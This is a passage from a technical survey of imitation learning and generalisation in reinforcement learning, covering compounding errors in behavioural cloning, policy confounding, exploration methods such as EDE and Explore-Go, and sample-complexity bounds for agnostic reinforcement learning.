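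Foster and colleagues gave the learner in their experiments the same network design as the expert, so a perfect copy was guaranteed to exist. The learner's shortfall did not grow noticeably with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where they found that longer sequences required a more complex expert.

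### Imperfect copies and continuous movements

Real learners often can't match their expert. For example, a human driver may remember a car that has gone out of sight, while the network copying the driver sees only the current picture. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues studied this case, which they call misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). They measured the distance between the distributions of the learner's episodes and the expert's. Even if some policy in the family comes close to the expert, training with the logarithmic loss can select one whose squared distance from the expert is larger by a factor of order $H$.

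No method that simply adds up a loss for each step, including the losses DAgger uses, can avoid this factor in general. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for extracting that information is impractical. For one simple family of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption. These results also apply to language models that learn to predict the next word, because next-word prediction is behavioural cloning with words as actions.

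Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) point to the same cause. Behavioural cloning's shortfall grew strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's grew less. Foster and colleagues had found that the horizon mattered little in similar tasks where the learner could match its expert. The paper therefore suggests that misspecification may be a more basic cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. Misspecification may also explain the kart's falls, because a linear formula for steering is unlikely to reproduce a person's driving exactly.

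Continuous actions cause a further difficulty. A learner that chooses between left and right can pick the correct action almost every time, but one that chooses a steering angle is nearly always off by a little. The probability of at least one disagreement in an episode is then close to 1, so a bound based on that probability is useless. The eventual error depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step makes a deviation 10% larger, an initial error of 0.01 becomes about 138 after 100 steps.

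*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that this exponential growth can occur even in a system that is stable without the learner, meaning that disturbances fade on their own. In its construction, the demonstrations fit two different pairs of system and expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't copy the expert. Any smooth, deterministic and memoryless policy that copies the expert well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually led to smaller errors than every learned policy.

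As in the epistemic POMDP, the data leave more than one environment possible, and memory or well-placed randomness can help. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less with a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise and can represent several different courses of action. Errors grew even less when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both this remedy and action chunking. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable on its own, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

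### Habits that work only on the usual path

A reinforcement learning agent has an advantage over one that imitates demonstrations, because it trains on the states it reaches itself and so experiences the results of its own mistakes. As it improves, however, it makes fewer mistakes and sees less of the environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that it can then learn false correlations created by its own behaviour. They call this policy confounding.

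The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal and -1 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location and has a memory of past observations.

At first the agent wanders, so it may be anywhere in the maze after either signal. To choose the right goal, it has to remember the colour. It then learns two efficient routes, an upper one after a green signal and a lower one after a purple signal. From then on, it is on the upper route only when the signal was green, so it can ignore the signal after its first move and still earn the highest possible return.

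Suppose the agent strays onto the other route in 10% of episodes. Ignoring the signal then lowers its average reward by 0.2 per episode, because it gets −1 instead of 1 each time it strays. If it strays in 1% of episodes, the reduction is 0.02, and if it never strays, there is none. So the better the agent gets at following its routes, the less training rewards it for remembering the colour.

In the language of causal inference, the agent has confused what it observes with what it would find after an intervention. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent uses, here only its location. The policy confounds this representation if, for example,

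$$R^\pi\big(\Phi(s), a\big) \ne R^\pi\big(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a\big).$$

The left side is the reward in the situations the policy produces, where reaching the green goal always earns 1. The "do" on the right side means placing the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, so it may earn 1 or −1.

To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower routes. With PPO, returns in both mazes rose at first. The return in the icy maze then fell as the agent settled on its routes, while the return in the training maze stayed high. They also swapped the remembered colour and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 training steps the colour strongly influenced choices near the goals, but by 100,000 steps that influence had disappeared.

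This failure differs from the ones the epistemic POMDP describes. The ice only forces the agent onto paths that were possible in the original maze, and the agent had taken such paths early in training. That experience had ruled out the wrong belief, but later training on a narrow set of paths made the agent forget what it had learned.

The results with DQN fit this explanation. With a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, which still held experience from earlier policies, DQN did equally well with and without ice. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 steps, its return on ice fell. Continuing to explore by taking 10% of actions at random prevented this drop, even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in this maze, but random noise was not enough in Key2Door, another test, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door.

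The problem can also occur when no information is hidden. In a third test, the agent could see both its row and its column, but its best path stayed in the top row, so it learned to ignore the row. It then failed when a diversion sent it to the bottom row.

All three environments are small grids built to bring out the effect, so they show that it exists but not how often it matters. However, Suau and colleagues cite earlier research on more complex games, in which agents based their actions on the game's timer or background clouds because these changed in step with the agents' progress.

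### How the advantage function weakens a habit

Many algorithms, including PPO, adjust a policy according to the advantage of each action,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after action $a$ and $V(s)$ is the average return from that state under the current policy. The usual reason for subtracting $V$ is to make learning less noisy. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, showed that it can also counteract policy confounding.

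Suppose the agent estimates $V$ only from $\Phi(s)$, the part of the state that it uses. Suau proves that the advantage is then

$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big),$$

where $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all those that look the same to the agent, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average return of the others. The more common a case is, the smaller the first factor, so habitual steps have less influence on the policy and rare ones have more.

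In the 2025 version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key but may learn to rely on its location alone. The table shows what happens when the agent moves right from the last cell before the door. Going through the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Chance of taking the best action | How often the agent has the key there | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|
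| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Training on $Q$ pushes the agent towards moving right with a weight of 1 each time it has the key, and doesn't push it at all when it lacks the key. If the agent trains on the advantage instead, the push from the common case, where it has the key, almost disappears as the policy improves, while a rare attempt to move right without the key strongly discourages that move.

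Subtracting $V$ does not change the average update over unlimited data, but it matters because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain no examples without the key. Larger batches helped agents that trained on $Q$ in Key2Door and in the diversion test, but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

In all three environments, PPO agents that trained on the advantage did well both on and off their usual paths, while those that trained on $Q$ did poorly off them. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it had failed in the 2023 tests. Suau attributes this to the way most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the habitual steps count heavily again when nearly all the advantages are close to zero. When Suau switched the rescaling on in Key2Door, the agent again failed off its usual path.

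The rescaled weights may be only part of the reason for the improvement. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on the advantage kept using varied routes, whereas those trained on $Q$ settled on one route for each colour. Varied routes would weaken the false correlation even without the rescaling. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments, and notes that training on the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes of its rewards.

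### False correlations in the training levels

A false correlation can also be present in the training levels before the agent acts. Langosco and colleagues (2022) studied such cases under the name goal misgeneralisation. According to Suau and colleagues, Langosco's team deliberately built training environments in which a feature correlated with the agent's objective, and found that agents could use the feature as a substitute for the objective. The earlier example of mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner has the same flaw. An agent couldn't learn whether the corner or the cheese earns the reward by trying more routes through those mazes, because the cheese is always in the corner. It would need levels with the cheese somewhere else.

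## Exploring more widely during training

In the Frozen T-Maze, agents that kept taking some random actions also kept using the coloured signal. Designers usually reduce exploration once an agent has found a good policy for its training levels. Further exploration may help an agent that will face new levels, because a state that is useless for solving the training levels can matter in a new one.

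An agent that knows the best route through every training maze still has to decide whether to spend more steps in the dead ends. A supervised learner with a fixed dataset doesn't face this choice, because its inputs have already been collected and it trains on all of them.

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates the point with a simplified version of BigFish, a Procgen game in which the agent eats smaller fish and dies if it touches a bigger one. Suppose that swimming up is the quickest way to a small fish in the training level. The rules "swim up" and "avoid the big fish" then earn the same return in training. An agent that has also tried slower routes, and has run into the big fish from several directions, is more likely to learn to avoid the big fish, which also works in other levels.

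### A grid with a new starting corner

To test the idea without a neural network, Jiang and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other move earns −0.04. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner instead. The best possible return is 1.88 in training, where the goal is four moves away, and 1.72 in the test, where it is eight moves away. An agent that never finds the goal gets a return of −10, because the episode stops after 250 steps.

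Two agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated return $Q(s,a)$ for every cell and move, and corrects one entry after each step. They differed only in how they explored. One took a random move with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the move with the highest estimate, a method called $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration. The other always took the move with the highest value of

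$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has made that move in that cell. This rule, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), gives a bonus to moves the agent has rarely tried. In the test, both agents stopped exploring and took the move with the highest estimate.

For each method, Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings, ran each one 100 times for 1,000 episodes, and reported the setting with the best average test return. Both agents soon earned the best possible return in training. In the test, the UCB agent reliably found a shortest route, with almost no variation between runs. The $\varepsilon$-greedy agent did far worse, and its results varied widely.

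The $\varepsilon$-greedy agent failed because it had bad estimates for cells it had seldom visited. A poor representation of the grid can't explain the failure, since the table has a separate entry for each cell. Every episode began in the top left corner, and random moves rarely lead far from there. If the agent never prefers to move down, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the chance of starting an episode with four moves down is about 1 in 2.6 million. With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the best setting, it is still only 1 in 390.

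The best UCB agent explored much more evenly. With $c = 45$, a move it had made 500 times in 50,000 steps would still have a bonus of 6.6, over three times the reward at the goal. A known result on Q-learning gives a reason this helps. The number of steps that guarantees accurate estimates everywhere is inversely proportional to how often the agent makes its rarest move.

Learning from whole episodes also helped. Two algorithms that do this explored in simple ways but still did better in the test than $\varepsilon$-greedy Q-learning, though not as well as UCB. After one successful episode, they can update every cell along the route, while Q-learning passes the information back one cell at a time.

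### Separating ignorance from chance

Counting visits works in a grid but not in a video game, where almost every picture is new. Jiang and colleagues instead proposed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), which estimates how uncertain the agent is about the value of each action. The uncertainty useful for exploration is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and remains however much the agent explores. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a very noisy sensor, which an agent may learn little from revisiting.

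In Procgen, differences between levels add a kind of randomness to the agent's returns. The same image can lead to a high return in one level and a low return in another, and the agent can't always tell which level it is in.

EDE's network has $M = 5$ output branches, each with its own estimate of the whole range of possible returns. A branch describes this range by $N = 200$ quantiles, which are values that divide it into equally likely parts. If $\theta_{ij}$ is quantile $j$ according to branch $i$, $\bar\theta_j$ is its average over the branches and $Q$ is the average of everything, then

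$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2.$$

For example, suppose there are two branches with two quantiles each. If both predict that the return will be 0 or 10 with equal probability, they agree, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 25. If one predicts 0 with certainty and the other predicts 10 with certainty, the epistemic part is 25 and the aleatoric part is 0. The average return is 5 and the total variance is 25 in both cases, but trying the action would resolve the uncertainty only in the second.

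During training, EDE takes the action with the highest $Q + \varphi_k\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}$. It runs 64 copies of the agent in parallel and gives each a different weight $\varphi_k$, from 18 down to about 0.5. The copies with high weights keep supplying data from unusual states, so the network doesn't forget those states once it has a good policy.

On Procgen, with the usual 200 levels and 25 million steps, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, which is the same kind of quantile-based learner but without this exploration. Test scores were much lower when total uncertainty guided exploration, instead of only its epistemic part. The table shows some average scores over five runs.

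| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test | IDAAC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Plunder | 6.1 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 23.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

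EDE scored higher than IDAAC on only five of the 16 games, though IDAAC's settings were tuned for each game and EDE's were tuned only on BigFish. EDE's strengths are almost the reverse of ExpGen's, which explores at test time and did well on Maze and Heist but not on BigFish or Dodgeball.

Much of EDE's advantage comes from playing the training levels better. On BigFish, it loses 5.4 points between training and test, almost the same as PPO's 5.5. On Dodgeball, EDE loses less than PPO (2.6 points against 3.7). Jiang and colleagues accept better training as a second explanation for their results, and note that both explanations can be true.

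QR-DQN also does poorly on Maze, Heist and Miner, so EDE's low scores there don't show that exploring did harm. Jiang and colleagues suspect that methods based on action values struggle with games that need long plans. Heist is still a clear case of exploration failing to produce generalisation, because EDE learned the training levels about as well as PPO but did worse on new ones.

EDE also improved results on Crafter, a survival game, when it replaced only the exploration method in an existing agent called Rainbow. After a million steps, the modified agent scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original Rainbow and 12.1% for the best specialised agent tested. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so this result shows faster learning across many worlds and is weak evidence about generalising from a few.

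### Levels the agent could and couldn't have reached

The agent could have walked to the test corner in the grid experiment during training. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from a training start. If a test episode begins in a reachable state, every later state in it is also reachable, so a policy that is optimal in all reachable states is optimal throughout that episode.

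Wider coverage clearly helps on such a test, but it is doubtful that this counts as generalisation. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, point out that a lookup table completely overfitted to the reachable states would pass perfectly. The grid experiment uses this kind of test, so it shows that agents can neglect parts of their training environment, but not that exploring prepares them for a different environment.

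A new maze is normally unreachable, because no action moves the walls. Weltevrede and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of test in Four Rooms, a small grid world of four rooms connected by doorways. They trained a DQN from 40 starting states that differed in doorway layout, agent position and goal position. In one test set, the agent was moved or turned, but the layout and goal stayed the same. In the other, the doorways were also changed to a layout the agent had never seen.

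The experimenters varied how long random exploration took to fade out, from the first tenth of training to all of it. Across 100 runs, longer exploration hardly changed the training return but raised the return on both test sets, including the one with unreachable states.

To find where in the network the improvement came from, they then kept the early layers, reset the later ones, and retrained the later ones on narrow data from the agent's usual paths. The network recovered its earlier test performance, and networks that had originally trained on more varied data still did better. The benefit therefore seems to come from the features the early layers had learned. Wider exploration also helped in the 5-by-5 grid, where there were no features to learn, so it can help in at least two ways.

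### Why useless states can act like data augmentation

In supervised learning, data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as cropped photographs, with their labels unchanged. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that exploring can have a similar effect, and build a small example to show how.

The agent has to reach the centre of a cross. It trains in four contexts, each with its own background colour and starting arm. On the best routes, each colour is always paired with the same direction, so the agent can learn to choose its direction from the colour and ignore where it is. PPO solved all four contexts but did not reliably solve the task on a white background.

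The agent can also move between the ends of the arms. This doesn't help it earn reward, but it lets the agent see every arm in every colour, so only position predicts the right direction. When the training data included these states, the agent did much better on a white background, which it had never seen.

Exploration can break a false correlation only if the agent can reach states in which the correlation fails, so exploring more widely wouldn't help in the mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner.

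### Extra states need correct answers

A photograph keeps its label after cropping, but an extra state in reinforcement learning comes without a label. A DQN trains its estimate for one step towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which depends on its own estimate for the next state $s'$. If exploration brought the agent to $s'$ and then led it to do something other than the action it rates highest, it has no evidence about that action. The target may then be wrong, and training on wrong targets can introduce new false correlations.

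Weltevrede and colleagues tried to get wide coverage and accurate targets together with a method called Explore-Go:

1. At the start of each training episode, an exploration policy that ignores the reward acts for a random number of steps, up to a set maximum.
2. The agent takes over from wherever it is and tries to solve the level as usual.
3. Only the data from step 2 goes into the agent's training.

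The agent then follows its own policy from the unusual state, so it finds out how much reward that policy gets from there. Explore-Go also works with PPO, which has to train on data from its current policy and so can't just add exploratory steps to a buffer.

In a larger Four Rooms experiment, with 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, Explore-Go improved the test return of both DQN and PPO over 20 runs. Weltevrede and colleagues also gave a DQN the part of EDE that runs parallel copies with different amounts of exploration. This agent tried more states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in the test. When they added the exploratory steps to Explore-Go's training data, its estimates became less accurate and its test return fell.

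As Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge, these results fit the argument about targets but don't prove it, because changing how an agent explores changes both its coverage and its accuracy. The comparison also left out EDE's ensemble, so it doesn't show that Explore-Go is better than the full EDE method.

A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy a finished Four Rooms agent, which scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in the test. Half of one dataset came from this agent and half from an exploration policy. Networks that learned the finished agent's choices for all these states generalised better than networks trained only on its own routes. Networks that learned the actions recorded in the data, including the explorer's, did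 considerably worse even though the states were the same, so the difference came from the actions they learned.

### What exploration costs and where it adds little

Exploring uses up steps that the agent could have spent practising the task. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go spent up to 50 steps of a 100-step episode on exploration and discarded them. These steps counted towards the 8 million that every method was given, so Explore-Go achieved its better test results with less training data, though with PPO its training return was lower. The exploration phase has to be long enough to add variety but short enough to leave enough data to train on. With PPO, Explore-Go also needs a second agent to do the exploring. EDE needs more computation, as each training step takes about 2.5 times as long as with QR-DQN.

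The gains from Explore-Go vary by task. In the shooting game *Doom*, with first-person pictures as input, Explore-Go helped agents trained with four possible goal positions do better when there were 14. On two simulated robot tasks with joint positions as input, Weltevrede and colleagues found only a slight advantage of "questionable significance", but with pictures as input, the gain was clear on one of the two. Most of their tasks involve reaching a place or a position, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for other goals.

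Two studies from 2025 give evidence that wide experience helps generalisation in other settings. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO with behavioural cloning on visual navigation in Habitat, a simulator. PPO succeeded more often in unseen environments, even when the cloned policy was given extra optimal demonstrations. Song attributes this to PPO's ability to combine pieces of past attempts, most of which had failed. Since the two agents also learned by different algorithms, the comparison can't show how much the failed attempts contributed.

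In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) studied agents that explore an environment and must then pursue rewards that were not specified in advance. The agents learned good policies from less data when they explored where epistemic uncertainty was high. In this setting only the reward is new, so an agent that has covered the environment well has much of what it needs.

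Wider coverage isn't always enough. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (2023) trained simulated robot arms on a quarter of the possible goal positions and tested them on the full set. It found that added coverage could largely explain the improvement from data augmentation in those tasks, but in a simpler navigation task the agent also needed more examples that earned a reward.

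The 2025 copying experiments also give a rough idea of how much extra states help compared with extra contexts. A simulated arm had to reach a target, and the position of its shoulder varied around a circle. The trained agent demonstrated the task in four training contexts, each with its own shoulder position and starting pose, and then from more starting poses in the same contexts. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

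| Data for the copying network | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
| Usual starting poses | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Plus poses from the other contexts | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Plus random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Random poses helped as much as carefully chosen ones, and the network could not reach the test's shoulder positions during training, so coverage of the test states cannot fully explain the improvement. But the network's test return was still less than half its training return. In a simpler version, where every context had the same pose relative to the shoulder, Weltevrede and colleagues varied the number of training contexts instead. Test return rose from 0.39 with two shoulder positions to 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight, almost as high as the training return of 1.16.

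## How much data each kind of learning needs

With eight shoulder positions to learn from, the network that copied the simulated arm did almost as well in the test as in training. Learning theorists try to work out such numbers in advance by proving how much data is enough, or too little, for every task of a given kind. The amount grows very slowly with the number of candidate predictors in supervised learning, but it can grow exponentially with the horizon in reinforcement learning.

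### One dataset for every candidate

We can score every predictor in a family $F$ on the same set of $n$ labelled examples, but a poor predictor may score well by luck.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. For one predictor, chosen in advance, the probability that its empirical risk is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The probability that this happens to at least one of $|F|$ predictors is at most $|F|$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, it is enough to have

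$$n \ge \frac{\log(2|F|/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With a million candidates, an error of at most 0.05 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 3,500 examples. With a billion candidates, it is about 4,900, only 1,400 more, because the same examples can be used to test every candidate. The predictor with the lowest empirical risk is then within 0.1 of the best in the family, since its own score and the best predictor's score can each be wrong by 0.05.

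Solving for the error instead gives a bound that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log|F|/n}$. Foster and Rakhlin also give a faster rate, $\log|F|/n$, for squared error when the family contains the true predictor.

Infinite families need another measure of size, such as the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li calls the supervised theory "more or less complete". In that theory, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and empirical risk minimisation needs close to the smallest possible number of examples. The thesis examines whether reinforcement learning can have a comparable theory.

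### Why a trajectory informs about so few policies

Seeing the result of only one action does limited harm by itself. Suppose a doctor picks one of $A$ treatments at random for each patient. The outcome is evidence about every policy that would have chosen the same treatment, and any given policy would have done so for one in $A$ patients on average. The doctor therefore needs roughly $A$ times as much data as a supervised learner, but for both, the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of policies.

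A trajectory (the states, actions and rewards of one episode) shows what a policy would have earned only if the policy would have taken the same action at every step. With 2 actions and 20 steps, a trajectory of uniformly random actions matches a given deterministic policy with probability $1/2^{20}$, about one in a million.

A learner can still use the same random trajectories to score all policies, by a method called importance sampling. If $R_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$, between 0 and 1, the estimated return of policy $\pi$ is

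$$\hat v(\pi) = \frac{A^H}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\pi \text{ matches trajectory } i]\; R_i .$$

Matches occur once in $A^H$ trajectories, so each counts $A^H$ times, which makes the estimate right on average. But its variance can be as large as $A^H$. Averaging this down to an error of $\epsilon$, for every policy in a family $\Pi$ at once, takes on the order of

$$\frac{A^H \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}$$

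trajectories. Chaudhry and Ren credit the result to Kearns, Mansour and Ng. The table gives its size for two actions, a million policies and an error of 0.05, leaving out constants.

| Steps per episode | Random trajectories |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 177,000 |
| 10 | 5.7 million |
| 20 | 5.8 billion |

At 20 steps, trying out each of the million policies separately would take fewer episodes, about $|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$, or 400 million. If the environment has few states, the learner can instead explore each of its $S$ states and $A$ actions, which takes an amount of data that grows with $SA$.

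Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, cite an earlier proof that no method improves much on the cheapest of the three in general. For some families, any learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; SA\}}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples. A binary tree with a reward at one of its end points shows why. After 20 left-or-right choices there are about a million end points, and each episode checks one. Finding the reward takes about 524,000 episodes on average. A supervised learner choosing among the same number of candidates would need about 3,500 examples for the accuracy given above.

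### Families of policies that remain learnable

The lower bound involves no assumptions about the family of policies, and some families are much easier than others. Jia and colleagues study agnostic policy learning, in which the learner tries to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in a given family. "Agnostic" means that the family need not contain an optimal policy and the learner makes no assumptions about the environment.

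One measure of a family of policies is its spanning capacity, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step, over all steps and all environments without randomness.

For example, suppose each policy presses a button in one particular state and does nothing in all others. The number of states, and so the number of policies, can be as large as we like. But in a 20-step episode without randomness, a policy either presses at one of the 20 steps or not at all, so the spanning capacity is 21. If policies may press in up to two states, it is 211. If they may press in any set of states, it is over a million.

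A small spanning capacity is enough if the learner has a simulator in which it can pick any state and action and see what follows. From the starting state, it simulates every action that some policy in the family would take, then does the same from each resulting state, until the last step. The resulting tree gives a sample return for every policy in the family, much as one labelled example gives a loss for every predictor. About $\log|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ trees are therefore enough. If the spanning capacity is $C$, each tree takes at most $HC$ queries, for a total on the order of

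$$\frac{H\,C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

In the button example, a tree takes at most 420 queries. Jia and colleagues also prove that every learner needs at least on the order of $C\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ queries, since a reward could be in any of $C$ places. The upper bound only requires a simulator that can return to states the learner has already visited, as in reloading a saved game.

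An agent that learns online, starting each episode afresh, can need far more data than one with a simulator. Jia and colleagues prove this with an environment made of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, where $H$ is the horizon. Each episode puts the agent at a random lock, and only some locks reward the correct sequence of actions. With a horizon of 20 steps there would be about a trillion locks, so an online agent would almost never meet the same one twice, while an agent with a simulator could return to a lock as often as necessary. The number of episodes the online agent needs grows faster than any polynomial in the horizon and the spanning capacity. This gap disappears if the environment's transitions are deterministic.

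Online learning becomes feasible again if the family also has what Jia and colleagues call the sunflower property, which means that every policy behaves like some member of a small core group except after passing through a few special states. The button policies have this property because each has only one special state. Neither the sunflower property nor a small spanning capacity is enough alone.

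### What simulators and restarts can do

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a family, so an easier environment might require less data. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this possibility using coverability. An environment has coverability $C$ if, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every state at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the family gives it. A low value means the policies all reach much the same states.

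They constructed environments with a coverability of 2 in which a deterministic learner that must return a policy from the family still needs exponentially many samples, even with a full simulator. Each environment is a combination lock, but the agent sees only a picture drawn at random from an enormous collection. Pictures never repeat in practice, so the agent can't tell whether it is still on the right path. A 20-step lock would have about a million pictures for each point on the right path and a trillion for each point off it. Querying the simulator with pictures chosen at random would find the right path about once in a million tries.

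Krishnamurthy and colleagues then let the learner start episodes from a distribution that covers the relevant states well, but did not let it return to a particular state. This also fails in the worst case. Combining the two kinds of access works, at least in environments where a small number of hidden states generate the pictures and each picture comes from only one of them. The learner can then build a small model that predicts the return of every policy in the family to within $\epsilon$. The amount of data grows with $\log|\Pi|$ and polynomially with the horizon, although the starting distribution has to meet a stricter coverage condition.

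An expert adviser doesn't always remove the problem either. Li considers a learner that can ask an expert for the value of any action in any state. If the expert's own policy belongs to the learner's family, the number of questions the learner needs again grows with $\log|\Pi|$. If it doesn't, the number can be at least proportional to the spanning capacity, so a mismatch between learner and expert causes problems here, as imperfect copying does in behavioural cloning.

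Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume, roughly, that whenever a policy's return is well below the best in the family, a small step towards some other member noticeably increases it. The tree with a single reward violates this condition. If the agent always goes left and the reward is at the far right, a small step that gives it a 1% chance of going right at each of 20 levels finds the reward, on average, once in $10^{40}$ episodes.

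Under this condition, the amount of data that several gradual policy-improvement methods need doesn't depend on the number of states. Sherman and colleagues estimated how well the condition holds in several standard environments and found reasonable values. Their theory mostly assumes that any mixture of two policies in the family also belongs to it, which is generally untrue of fixed-size neural networks.

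### Similar environments with different solutions

An agent that has to do well in several environments might need less data if the environments are similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, asked how similar they must be. Their environments share states and actions. For each state and action, rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ between environments, and transition probabilities differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

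If these differences are tiny, solving one environment is enough, because the return of any policy differs between two environments by at most $H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$. For 100 steps and differences of 0.0001, this bound is 0.02. For differences of 0.01, it is 2, which is uninformative because returns lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues therefore add the requirement that one policy $\pi^*$ works in all the environments, in two versions:

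- **Weak Proximity:** in every environment $M$, $\pi^*$ comes within $\alpha$ of the best possible return from the starting state $s_0$, so $V_M^{s_0}(\pi^*) \ge \max_\pi V_M^{s_0}(\pi) - \alpha$.
- **Strong Proximity:** the same holds from every state $s$, including states that $\pi^*$ itself would never visit, so $V_M^{s}(\pi^*) \ge \max_\pi V_M^{s}(\pi) - \alpha$.

Weak Proximity isn't enough to guarantee efficient learning. Malik and colleagues construct environments that have the same transitions but whose rewards differ by about $1/H$. The policy $\pi^*$ is exactly optimal in all of them, and a simple search quickly solves any single one. Finding a policy that does nearly as well across all of them can still take on the order of $\min\{A^H, 2^d\}$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. This holds even if the learner has a simulator and free access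 to new environments. They prove the same result for environments with identical rewards and slightly different transitions.

In a simplified example, a set of mazes all have the layout of the binary tree. Each maze has its own trail of small rewards, each worth $1/H$, leading to some end point. Every maze also has a reward of 1 at one end point shared by all the mazes, with no trail leading to it. An agent can solve any one maze by following its trail. But positions look the same in every maze, so a policy that chooses moves by position takes the same route in all of them. The only route that succeeds in every maze is the one to the shared end point, and following the trails in individual mazes gives the agent no information about where that is.

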